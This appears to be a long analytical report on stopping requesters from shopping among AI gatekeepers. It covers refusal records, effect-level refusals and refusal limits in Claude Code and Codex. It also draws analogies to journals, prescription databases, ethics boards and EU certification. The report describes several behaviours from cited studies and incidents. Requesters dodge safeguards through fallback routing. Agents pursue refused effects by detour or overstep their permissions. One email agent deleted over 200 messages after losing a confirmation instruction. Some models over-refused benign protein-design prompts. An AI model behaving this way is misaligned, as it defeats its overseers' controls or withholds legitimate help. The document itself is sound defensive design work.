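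The gateway must distinguish outages from refusals, and its designers should be cautious about rerouting requests after failures that requesters can cause. For example, a common type of fallback setting sends a request to another provider when the prompt is too long, which lets anyone avoid their assigned gatekeeper by making their prompt too long.

Updates raise another problem, because a new version may decide differently, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on benign protein-design prompts. If an update cancels old refusals, requesters can wait for the next release and try again, but permanent refusals would keep requests blocked by mistakes the developer has since fixed. The bank rules suggest a middle course, in which old findings carry over until somebody reviews them. The company could rerun a sample of past refusals on the new version, have people check the changed verdicts, and then release requests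 in groups. Requesters shouldn't be able to choose between versions in the meantime.

### When the first gatekeeper is wrong

Sticky routing makes the first gatekeeper's mistakes final. A biologist assigned at random to one of the 19 models in Weidener and colleagues' protein-design test would have almost one chance in three of getting one of the six that often refused benign prompts. The biologist couldn't then switch to another model, and a colleague might get routine help that the biologist can't, only because they were randomly assigned different models.

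Wrong approvals also persist. A harmful requester who draws the lenient gatekeeper keeps it, and no refusal alerts anyone. In the five-gatekeeper example, the lenient gatekeeper accounts for 6 of the 6.8 percentage points that still get through. Removing it from the draw would lower the figure to 1%, a much larger reduction than any improvement in tying requests to their first gatekeeper could achieve.

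A company should therefore test gatekeepers before they enter the draw and leave out those that do badly on either kind of error. Random assignment makes later checks easier, because it keeps the gatekeepers' refusal rates comparable. The company also needs a way to overturn wrong refusals, such as an appeal to a reviewer the requester doesn't choose. Without one, honest employees will take their work to personal accounts, where requests aren't tied to their first gatekeeper.

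## Recording refusals so that later checks inside one system see them

Some requests reach a second gatekeeper even under sticky routing. The first may be down, a new version may replace it, or an agent may switch to a tool that a different gatekeeper guards. If the second gatekeeper has no access to the earlier refusal, it evaluates the request as new. A company can prevent this by recording each refusal and making later gatekeepers check the record before they decide.

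### What the record holds

Suppose the permission classifier at the fictional Penmarrow Assays stops the coding agent from uploading a customer file to an unknown website. A log entry that reads "upload tool: denied" would be useless to a gatekeeper on another route, because it leaves out what the company wanted to prevent. A useful record has six parts.

| Part | Penmarrow's entry (fictional) | What a later gatekeeper uses it for |
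|---|---|---|
| Outcome refused | The customer file reaches someone outside the company | Recognising the same request in another form |
| Reason | The recipient isn't on the approved list (transfer rule, version 7) | Checking whether the facts or the rule have changed |
| Scope | Every tool and sub-agent working for this developer | Deciding whether the refusal applies |
| Time | 14:05 on 3 December | Putting refusals and approvals in order |
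| Gatekeeper | Permission classifier, version 12 | Judging how much weight the refusal deserves |
| Expiry | Ends if the data protection officer approves the recipient; someone reviews it after 30 days | Knowing who can lift the refusal, and when |

The recorded reason for a refusal can easily be too brief. In most Claude Code sessions, according to Anthropic's documentation, the stated reason is only the name of the rule that the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". A gatekeeper given only that name has to start again or refuse everything similar, whereas one also given the fact that the recipient was the problem can approve the same file for an approved recipient.

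The record should also distinguish a refusal from a check that failed to return a usable verdict. Anthropic leaves actions blocked by such failures off Claude Code's list of recent denials. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, likewise says that Codex tells the agent a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. This distinction is sensible because an outage isn't evidence about the request. The company should still log these failures somewhere, or nobody will notice if they become frequent.

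The gatekeeper that refuses a request should record the refusal in the same step. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, explains that if a program enforces a decision and logs it separately, the log can omit or misstate the decision. It therefore creates the decision and its log entry together from the same data, and each refusal entry includes the requesting agent, the capability it asked for and the exact reason. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) also stores the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that matches the record to the request. After a policy update, the version helps the company find refusals that rest on an old rule.

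The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends storage that accepts only additions, because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. It also warns that a complete log, with the full task and any personal data the agent retrieved, is a valuable target. The record that later gatekeepers read can be much smaller. Penmarrow's entry identifies the customer file but omits its contents, and the full input can stay in a separate log that fewer people can open.

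Every gatekeeper on a route to the outcome, including those that check sub-agents, must read the record before deciding. But a record can't protect a route that has no gatekeeper, such as the email tool of Penmarrow's reporting agent, so the company has to add a check there first.

### Refusing an effect instead of a call

An *effect-level refusal* forbids an outcome by any route, not only through the call or wording that was refused. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a session with an agent. Let D_t be the set of effects that the host, the software running the agent, has refused up to step t. No call after step t may produce an effect in D_t, whichever tool the agent uses. Refusing a single tool call is weaker because the other routes are restricted only by whatever rules the company has written for them.

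Lian and colleagues left recovery advice out of refusals and had the host record refused effects. Agents' completion of refused high-risk actions fell from 63% to zero, and they still recovered from ordinary faults 82% of the time, compared with 83% before. The zero follows from the design, because the test software could recognise every refused effect. Recognising them will often be harder in real systems. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a security monitor that records the capability, target, scope and supporting evidence of each effect it refuses. For the rest of the session, the monitor consults those records before running its ordinary checks.

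An entry covering all customer data leaving the company would also block the monthly figures that Penmarrow's finance team sends to its accountants, while an entry covering only this file and this website would let the agent send the same file to a different unknown site. The scope of the entry in the table is between these two, and whoever reviews it after 30 days can adjust it.

Refusals should be broad, but approvals that override them should be narrow. In Codex, a user can approve one recently refused action for one retry. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, and the retry still goes to the automatic reviewer, which is shown the user's approval but can refuse again. In Claude Code, a user who wants to clear a block in conversation has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

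Some refusals should stand even when the user asks to override them. Anthropic calls these "hard" denials and separates them from "soft" ones, which a user's explicit request can override. Companies can add their own rules to either list, so the short list of serious harms that every gatekeeper must refuse belongs under the hard denials.

### Limits on repeated refusals

A system that can't recognise effects can still count refusals. If Claude Code's classifier refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, automatic approval pauses and the user is asked to decide. Approving the prompted action turns automatic approval back on. These limits aren't configurable. Codex also has a limit of three refusals in a row, but its longer limit is ten refusals in the last 50 reviews. When an agent reaches either limit, Codex ends the agent's current turn (its work on the user's latest message).

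Isolated mistakes by the classifier should almost never trigger the limits. At its false refusal rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions to make twenty independent errors, and the chance that it would wrongly refuse any given three actions is about one in 16 million. So when an agent does reach a limit, its refusals probably share a cause. Anthropic says the usual cause is that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, such as which servers it trusts. A triggered limit is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but still a good reason to investigate.

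The limits give less protection against an agent that is overstepping. The classifier missed 17% of real cases of this kind. If each attempt independently had that chance of approval, 43% of harmful actions would get through within three attempts and 98% within twenty. The true figures are probably lower, because a classifier that refuses an action once is likely to refuse it again. An effect-level refusal would keep the figure at 17%, because the first refusal would also block every later attempt at the same effect. A count is still useful as a backstop for repeated attempts that the system fails to link.

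When Claude Code runs non-interactively, there may be nobody to prompt. Anthropic's engineering article described ending the process in that case, but according to the current documentation, the refused action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. A company that runs agents overnight should therefore set its own stopping rule or route these prompts to someone on call.

### When passing the decision to a person helps

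The person may be more lenient than the classifier, as the testers were in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The testers also became less careful as a session went on, and the limit of twenty refusals is most likely to take effect late in a session.

However, the user knows what they meant, which the classifier has to infer from the conversation. When Anthropic's engineers examined the classifier's misses, they found that it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

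Passing a decision to the user is therefore most useful when the system is unsure what the user wanted. It is much less useful for judging how dangerous an action is, since a developer may have no idea whether an unfamiliar website is safe, and someone on the security team would be a better choice. The reason in the refusal record can help the system choose whom to ask, as long as it is specific enough to show whether the doubt is about the user's intent or the action's danger.

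People also seem to engage more when they can judge a whole proposal instead of one command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Many rejected plans probably weren't what the user had in mind, so the gap doesn't measure vigilance about safety alone.

Many refusals can be resolved without a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex carries on after a refusal and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the reviewer examined 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Codex gives the agent the reason for a refusal and an instruction not to pursue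 the same outcome by a workaround. That instruction expresses an effect-level refusal in words, but it depends on the agent obeying, whereas a record that every gatekeeper checks does not.

### When an agent's own notes are wrong

An agent that relies on its own memory for what it may and may not do can lose that information. Many agents keep notes between tasks or condense long conversations to save space. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) mentions an incident from February 2026 in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when its software condensed the conversation. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

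Cerruti and colleagues then measured how often such errors happen. In their test, one model reads an organisation's history of permissions, restrictions and later changes, and writes a memory. A second model sees only that memory and a request, and decides whether to act. Separate software tracks the correct permissions, so no one has to interpret the results. They tested seven models as writers and two as decision-makers, in procurement, cybersecurity and finance.

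In one example, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches only. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record has no authority to change the permission, but the writer adds refreshments to the memory. The second model then orders $6,000 of refreshments, apparently within the rules.

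Writers that saw the whole history at once made few mistakes, and the second model carried out only about 1% of unauthorised requests. When writers updated the memory piece by piece, as a long-running agent would, the second model carried out an average of 15% with free-text memories and 28% with structured ones. Structured memories wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and the second model acted on this false permission in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers corrected only the memory, it carried out the unauthorised request in 1 of 390 trials. A more careful second model would have helped little, because the action looked legitimate to anyone who trusted the memory.

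The agent's own log caused errors too. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the second model's decisions back into the history, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no relevant content. Nearly all of these failures came from reading an escalation, an order or a refusal as permission. Overall, feeding the decisions back mostly blocked legitimate work, which fell 14.3 percentage points below the comparison group, while unauthorised actions rose by less than 3 points.

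The repairs had drawbacks. Keeping only permissions whose sources all had authority to grant them cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2%. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates worked better. It cut unauthorised actions from 27.7% to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones overall, though the writer had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit also faded quickly. In one small test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

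The cases were artificial and deliberately difficult, so real agents may make fewer errors, but the incident with the email agent shows that the problem also occurs outside tests. Claude Code has a related weakness. If a user says "don't push", its classifier blocks matching actions, but it finds that instruction by rereading the conversation each time. The instruction can disappear when the software condenses the conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a block must be guaranteed. For the same reason, gatekeepers should read refusals from the original record, never from an agent's summary of it.

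### What the next gatekeeper should see

Even an accurate record of a refusal can distort the next decision. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 133 novice reviewers, mostly students at leading American universities, assessed 19 machine-learning papers. About half of them saw a note on the first page saying that the NeurIPS conference had rejected the paper in 2019. The note was the same for every paper, whatever its real history. Reviewers who saw it scored the papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30).

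The effect is modest, but it could decide borderline cases. It may differ for experienced reviewers, whom the study didn't include. The reviewers who saw the note were no less confident in their scores, so asking a gatekeeper for its confidence probably wouldn't reveal the note's influence.

AI gatekeepers can be much more sensitive to earlier decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models decided on requests after seeing three past cases. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised one DeepSeek model's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Four of the seven models shifted their decisions towards the recorded outcomes, and an added instruction reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The past cases were different requests, so the study doesn't show how strongly a model would react to an earlier refusal of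 the same request.

A refusal is some evidence of harm, so it can be reasonable to become more suspicious after one. But if the second gatekeeper refuses partly because the first did, a third shouldn't treat the two refusals as independent judgements, because that would count the same evidence twice.

A designer can show the next gatekeeper the refusal, hide it until the gatekeeper has made a first judgement, or show only the reason. Showing the refusal is best when the refusal should stand unless something has changed. The next gatekeeper then only has to check for a relevant change, such as whether the recipient is now on the approved list. However, a wrong refusal is likely to persist, because seeing it biases later gatekeepers towards refusing.

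Hiding the refusal at first is better when the company wants a real second opinion, such as on a borderline request or a disputed refusal. The AISTATS conference did something similar in 2017, when it hid some papers' earlier reviews from senior committee members until the initial reviewing was over. The system should save the gatekeeper's first judgement before revealing the refusal, because people adjust their views to match others'. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which reviewers of medical grant applications saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Almost half changed their own scores, nearly always towards the ones they had seen. The system must also hold the action until the gatekeeper has seen the refusal and confirmed the decision. Otherwise, the requester gets another attempt with a gatekeeper that hasn't seen the refusal.

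A compromise is to show the next gatekeeper only the reason, such as "check whether this recipient is approved," without saying that anyone refused. This directs attention to the right fact without showing a verdict that a model might copy. A person may still guess that someone refused, and a wrong reason will direct attention to the wrong fact. None of these studies compared the three options, so a company should try them on its own test items before choosing.

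### Approval screens organised by consequence

A person who receives an escalated request also needs to see what the action would lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are fine, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records. An ordinary prompt shows the file name and the recipient, which isn't enough to spot the problem.

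The researchers had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
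| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen quotes the user's restriction and states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, with links to the evidence. It describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it is one.

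Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead the people relying on it.

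The consequence screen takes about twice as long as the plain prompt, and people refused somewhat more legitimate requests with it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. If 1% are, the study's rates imply about 19 extra refusals of legitimate requests for each extra unsafe one that a reviewer stops. If 27% are, as among the refused requests in the earlier Bayes example, the rates imply only one extra wrong refusal for every two extra unsafe requests stopped. These ratios are rough, because the volunteers knew nothing about the fictional company's work and saw far more unsafe requests than most approvers will. Still, they support keeping the plain prompt for routine actions and using the consequence screen when a request reaches a person after a refusal.

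## Sharing refusals between separate organisations

The fictional Penmarrow Assays can make every gatekeeper in its own system read one record of refusals, but if an employee takes a refused question to a personal account with another company, that company has no record of the refusal. Each provider would benefit from seeing the others' refusals, since a refusal is some evidence that a request is harmful. But a provider that discloses its own refusals mainly helps its competitors and may lose customers.

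### Why certifiers hide rejections

Academic journals, rating agencies and other certifiers face a similar choice, and most of them keep rejections secret. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) use a model to explain why in *Fear of Rejection?*.

1. A seller has a product of high quality, low quality or no use to anyone. Neither the seller nor the buyers know which.
2. The seller picks a certifier. A demanding certifier approves only high quality and hides its rejections. A lesser one approves both high and low quality.
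3. A seller whom the demanding certifier rejects can go to the lesser one, at the cost of a delay.
4. Buyers see the final certificate but not the earlier rejection. In the simplest version, they pay what a product with that certificate is worth on average.

Suppose that a high-quality product is worth 100 and a low-quality one 40, that half of the usable products are high quality, and that the delay costs a tenth of the sale price. If every seller went straight to the lesser certifier, its certificate would be worth 70. A single seller could then make 81.5 on average by trying the demanding certifier first. Every seller has the same reason to try, so soon only rejected products reach the lesser certifier. Once buyers realise this, its certificate is worth only 40. Sellers now make 68 on average, less than the 70 they would have made if nobody had tried the demanding certifier.

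A law that made rejections public would solve the sellers' problem. Trying the demanding certifier first would still earn a seller 68, but a seller with no rejection on record could earn 70 by going straight to the less demanding one. Farhi and colleagues prove that compulsory disclosure never leaves sellers worse off in their model, provided that sellers settle on the outcome that is best for them when several are possible.

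Certifiers won't disclose rejections voluntarily, because no seller prefers a certifier that does. Even an agreement among all the demanding certifiers would fail, since it would make them less attractive as a group. This result depends on sellers choosing the certifier, and it holds even if someone else pays. The paper's main exception is university entrance tests, where the colleges have more say. The American SAT used to report all of a student's attempts. In 2009 its owner began letting students choose which scores to send, and critics suspected it feared losing students to a rival test that already allowed this.

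Buyers don't always gain from disclosure. When sellers stop trying the demanding certifier, buyers can no longer tell high quality from low. In one version of the model, the seller charges keen and less keen buyers the same price. If the average product looks good enough, the seller sets a price that everyone will pay, and keen buyers get a bargain on every product. Otherwise the seller charges the most that keen buyers will pay, and those buyers lose the bargains they used to get on products certified as high quality.

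### Which assumptions fit AI providers

The model's account of incentives fits AI providers well. Users choose their provider, and few would want a refusal shared with other providers. Even honest users would have reason to object, because filters often refuse legitimate work. Voluntary sharing will therefore probably stay limited to conduct so serious that no provider wants the customer.

Other assumptions don't fit. Sellers start with the demanding certifier because buyers value its certificate more, but someone with a harmful request may go straight to a lenient provider, leaving no refusal to share. The model's certifiers also never make mistakes, whereas AI gatekeepers do, so disclosure would count against people who had done nothing wrong. Sellers benefit from compulsory disclosure only because it restores the value of the lesser certificate, which is no help to a person who just wants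 an answer. The model explains well why providers keep refusals to themselves, but it gives no reason to expect that their users would benefit from a law requiring providers to share them.

### Prescription databases

The best evidence on what sharing achieves comes from American medicine. Some patients collect opioids from several doctors to misuse or sell, a practice called doctor shopping. Nearly every state has responded by building a prescription database where doctors and pharmacists can look up a patient's history.

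*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) tested these databases using insurance claims from Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people. Between 2007 and 2013, seventeen states introduced a database that doctors were free to ignore, while ten began requiring doctors to consult theirs in at least some circumstances. The study compared changes in opioid use in each group with changes in other states.

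The optional databases did not reduce misuse. Where doctors had to check the database, the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers in six months fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by over 15%, according to the working-paper version by Buchmueller and Carey. Only 2.3% of opioid users had that many prescribers, so the first fall was about 0.2 percentage points. The requirement had no effect on the use of antidepressants or statins, which patients have little reason to seek from several doctors. This makes it more likely that the requirement caused the change.

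The optional databases probably failed because hardly anyone used them. In Florida, fewer than one physician in ten had created a login after a year. When New York made checks compulsory in 2013, daily queries rose from under 400 to over 40,000. If AI providers agreed to share refusals, they could avoid this problem by having software do the checking.

However, the information in the database explains only part of the effect. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) studied emergency department visits after Kentucky introduced its requirement. Prescribing fell even for patients with no recent opioid prescriptions, whose records gave a doctor no reason to refuse. The paper attributes this to the trouble of logging in and checking, which it estimates caused 69% of the total fall in prescribing, with information causing the other 31%. Doctors still prescribed opioids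 to these patients as often for fractures, but much less often for low back pain, for which opioids are considered inappropriate.

An automatic check between AI providers would involve no hassle, so the results from medicine may overstate its effect. But the 31% is an average over all patients. Prescribing fell most for patients with a history of doctor shopping or very large doses, so information probably matters more for the people such a system is meant to catch.

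Some patients turned to sources that the database didn't cover. Buchmueller and Carey found that people in states with a requirement got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, whose databases were rarely connected. NBER's *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022) summarises research by Balestra, Liebert, Maestas and Sherry, who estimate that one in six people who lost access to prescription opioids after a database began operating started using heroin. Deaths from prescription opioids fell by 7%, but more deaths from heroin and fentanyl cancelled out the improvement.

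More recent work is bleaker. Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, looked at overdose deaths by county from 2013 to 2020. After states required checks, opioid deaths rose by 14% among white people, 23% among Black people and 32% among Hispanic people.

| Study | Policy | Effect on prescriptions | Effect on harm |
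|---|---|---|---|
| Buchmueller and Carey | Compulsory checks, 2007–2013 | 8% fewer opioid users with five or more prescribers | No significant change in opioid poisonings |
| NBER summary | Introduction of a database | 13% fewer patients with an opioid prescription | No change in total opioid deaths |
| Joshi and colleagues | Compulsory checks, 2013–2020 | Not studied | 15% more opioid overdose deaths |

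The last figure is an association, and fentanyl was spreading while the requirement expanded from two states to thirty-six. By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* links compulsory checks to fewer deaths from natural opioids and methadone. It is therefore unclear whether the checks increased or reduced deaths overall, but there is good evidence that some patients switched to other sources.

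People refused by AI providers could also switch, for example to a model run on their own computer, which a register shared by the largest laboratories wouldn't cover. But the consequences may be less serious than in medicine, where the substitute was often deadlier than the original drug. If the models outside the register are less capable, someone who wants to do harm will get less help from them.

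The databases also differ from a register of refusals because they list the prescriptions doctors wrote, not the ones they declined to write. This works for opioids because the harm comes from many approvals combined. A similar record of approvals could help against someone who splits a dangerous project among several AI providers, each of which sees only a harmless-looking part. It would do little about a single harmful answer, because the requester would already have the answer by the time the approval was recorded.

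### Telling ethics reviewers about earlier reviews

Before testing a new drug or device on people in the United States, a company generally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. Many boards belong to universities, but others are independent businesses that the company can choose among. In 1998 the health department's inspector general reported hearing of "a few situations" in which researchers unhappy with one board had switched to another without telling the new board about the first, and recommended requiring applicants to disclose earlier reviews.

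The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on such a rule in 2002 and dropped the idea four years later. According to the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), the agency received 55 comments, and most commenters reported little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping for a board. Many warned that exchanging information would add to boards' workload, and some feared delays. The federal office that oversees research on people said it had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly. The FDA concluded that it either didn't happen or wasn't a big enough problem to justify a rule.

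This reasoning is weak because boards that aren't told about earlier reviews can't know how common they are. A hospital official quoted in *Under scrutiny* wrote that boards and researchers were "operating in a vacuum". The FDA would have received much the same comments whether shopping was rare or widespread. The worries about cost were more reasonable, especially for studies with many sites.

Three years later, Congress's investigators showed how differently the boards could judge the same study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the Government Accountability Office invented a medical device, a company and a researcher with a forged medical licence, and sent the proposed study to three independent boards. None of them questioned the licence. One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits and described it in its minutes as "probably very safe". An employee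 of the second board called it "junk", and a member of the third said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The test shows that shopping around could work, but it can't show how often real companies do it, because it involved only three boards, which the investigators had picked partly for their light paperwork. It also reveals two weaknesses in the FDA's proposal. The rule would have relied on applicants to report earlier reviews, and a company that forges a medical licence is unlikely to admit to a refusal. The investigators also withdrew their study from the two boards that had criticised it before any further review, so a rule that covered only final refusals might have missed both.

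The investigators also created their own review board, registered it with the health department, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company submitted a study to it, seeking to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Any scheme for sharing refusals therefore has to check who its members are, or a requester could add a gatekeeper inclined to approve its requests.

The FDA has since taken a different approach, proposing in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) that all American institutions in the same study rely on a single board. This would stop boards at different sites from reaching conflicting decisions, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company from picking a lenient board for the whole study.

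### European rules for certifiers

European law deals with both weaknesses. Many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Under Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation, as reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, a manufacturer can choose its notified body but can't apply to two at once for the same assessment. If the manufacturer withdraws before a decision, the notified body must tell the others through a shared electronic system. The regulation also requires manufacturers to declare earlier refusals and withdrawals when they apply elsewhere, and notified bodies to record the certificates they refuse.

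A manufacturer therefore can't hide a refusal by keeping quiet, or avoid one by withdrawing at the last moment. It can still apply to a second notified body, but that body will know about the first one's decision. These rules don't stop it from starting with the most lenient notified body.

The EU's AI Act has similar rules for high-risk AI systems that need outside certification. An applicant must declare in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they refuse or withdraw. These rules have had little chance to work so far because an amending law, which Cooley reports entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. According to Data Protection Report (2026), those obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for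 AI built into regulated products. Even then, the developers of most stand-alone systems will be able to assess their own products without a notified body.

Certification suits this kind of rule because the applicants are identifiable companies and each review takes a long time. A chat service couldn't handle every refused question this way. The rules would be easier to copy where a company applies for special access, such as when a security firm asks several laboratories for a model with fewer restrictions on hacking. The laboratories could ask about earlier applications and notify each other of refusals and withdrawals.

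### What online services and AI laboratories share

Online services already exchange some information about serious abuse. The most established method uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. A company can compare the hash of each upload with a shared list and recognise a known image of child abuse without holding a copy of it. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a similar list for terrorist material. Some types of hash still match after small changes to an image, but hashes are much less useful for requests to an AI model, because a requester can ask for the same thing in completely different words.

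Lantern, which an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, comes closer to sharing refusals. Its members exchange signals, such as usernames or email addresses, about accounts and behaviour linked to child sexual exploitation. This helps when an offender meets a child on one service and moves the conversation to another. A signal is meant only as a lead, so each company investigates under its own rules before acting.

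AI developers share warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. This information could help a laboratory recognise a new kind of misuse, but the laboratory doesn't learn from it that another has just refused a particular person. There appears to be no public evidence of a shared register of such refusals.

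All of these schemes focus on severe harms, as the model of certifiers predicts. A company loses little business by reporting someone no competitor would want as a customer, but it would lose far more by reporting every biologist whose question its filter had refused.

### Wrong entries, privacy and competition

A register of all refusals would consist mostly of mistakes. In the earlier Bayes example, only 27% of refused requests were harmful, so 73% of the entries would concern people who had made legitimate requests. If a person reviewed every refusal before listing it, independently and with the same error rates, the share of wrong entries would fall to 13%, but the register would also leave out a tenth of the harmful requests that were refused.

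Being listed could do more damage than the original refusal. A biologist wrongly refused by one provider can normally go to another, but a shared entry might lead other providers to refuse her too. Even a provider that makes its own decision may judge more harshly after seeing the entry, as novice reviewers did when they learned that a conference had rejected a paper. Prescription databases have harmed honest patients in similar ways. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review of policies for reducing opioid use, notes that checking these databases can strain trust between patients and doctors and leave pain undertreated.

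Privacy is a reason to share as little as possible. A prompt can reveal an illness, a legal problem or unpublished research, so an entry should contain an account identifier, a category of harm and a date, but not the prompt itself. Hashing email addresses gives less protection than it seems to, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches.

The law may also forbid useful sharing. In the years Buchmueller and Carey studied, a Medicare drug insurer that suspected a patient of abuse wasn't allowed to tell the patient's next insurer. In Europe, companies need a legal basis for exchanging personal data, and people have a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

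Competition law is another constraint. If rival providers agreed to turn away everyone on a list, a regulator could treat the agreement as a collective boycott. The risk is lower if they share only facts and each decides for itself what to do, as Lantern's members are supposed to. Independent decisions also make it less likely that one provider's mistake will exclude someone everywhere. Membership should be open to smaller providers on fair terms. Otherwise the largest companies would have a safety tool their competitors lacked, and harmful requesters could turn to the providers left out.

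American credit reporting offers a model for correcting mistakes. Consumers can see their files and dispute an entry, and the credit bureau must then investigate, usually within 30 days. An AI register would need a similar process, with reviewers who didn't make the original decision. It would also have to notify the people it lists, since nobody can challenge an entry they don't know about. Notification may alert a malicious user, so providers might reasonably delay it during an active investigation, but not indefinitely. When an entry is wrong, every provider that received it must also receive the correction, because deleting the entry from the register won't reopen an account that another company has already closed.

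## Comparing the designs on one worked example, with an appeal route

The remedies are hard to compare because each was presented with its own numbers. This example applies them all to the same three gatekeepers, whose error rates are invented.

| Gatekeeper | Miss rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 12% |
| Middle | 10% | 6% |
| Lenient | 20% | 2% |

Suppose the three gatekeepers decide independently on each request. Requesters who can choose start with the lenient gatekeeper, and those who are refused keep trying as long as the design allows. Where the system records refusals, assume each later gatekeeper halves its normal miss rate and doubles its normal false refusal rate. Appeals go to a separate reviewer with a 2% miss rate and a 10% false refusal rate.

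| Design | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests finally refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient gatekeeper only | 20% | 2% |
| Free choice, all three tried | 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 31.6% | 0.12 × 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.01% |
| Recorded refusals, lenient first | 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.975 = 25.9% | 0.02 × 0.12 × 0.24 = 0.06% |
| Common rules at the middle level, three independent tries | 1 − 0.90³ = 27.1% | 0.06³ = 0.02% |
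| Common rules at the middle level, one shared verdict | 10% | 6% |
| Random assignment, no second try | (5% + 10% + 20%) / 3 = 11.7% | (12% + 6% + 2%) / 3 = 6.7% |
| Random assignment, one appeal | 11.7% + 88.3% × 0.02 = 13.4% | 6.7% × 0.10 = 0.7% |
| Any two of the three must approve | 0.005 + 0.010 + 0.020 − 2 × 0.001 = 3.3% | 0.0072 + 0.0024 + 0.0012 − 2 × 0.000144 = 1.1% |
| All three must approve | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.1% | 1 − 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.98 = 18.9% |

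When requesters can choose freely among the three gatekeepers, all three refuse only about one legitimate request in 7,000, but nearly a third of harmful requests get through. Shared rules barely improve on this if requesters still get three independent tries, but they help much more if all three gatekeepers return the same verdict.

Recording refusals lowers the harmful share from 31.6% to 25.9%. Even if later gatekeepers upheld every recorded refusal, 20% of harmful requests would still get through on the lenient gatekeeper's first verdict. The record doesn't affect which gatekeeper reviews a request first, so a company that relies on it also has to control who picks the first gatekeeper.

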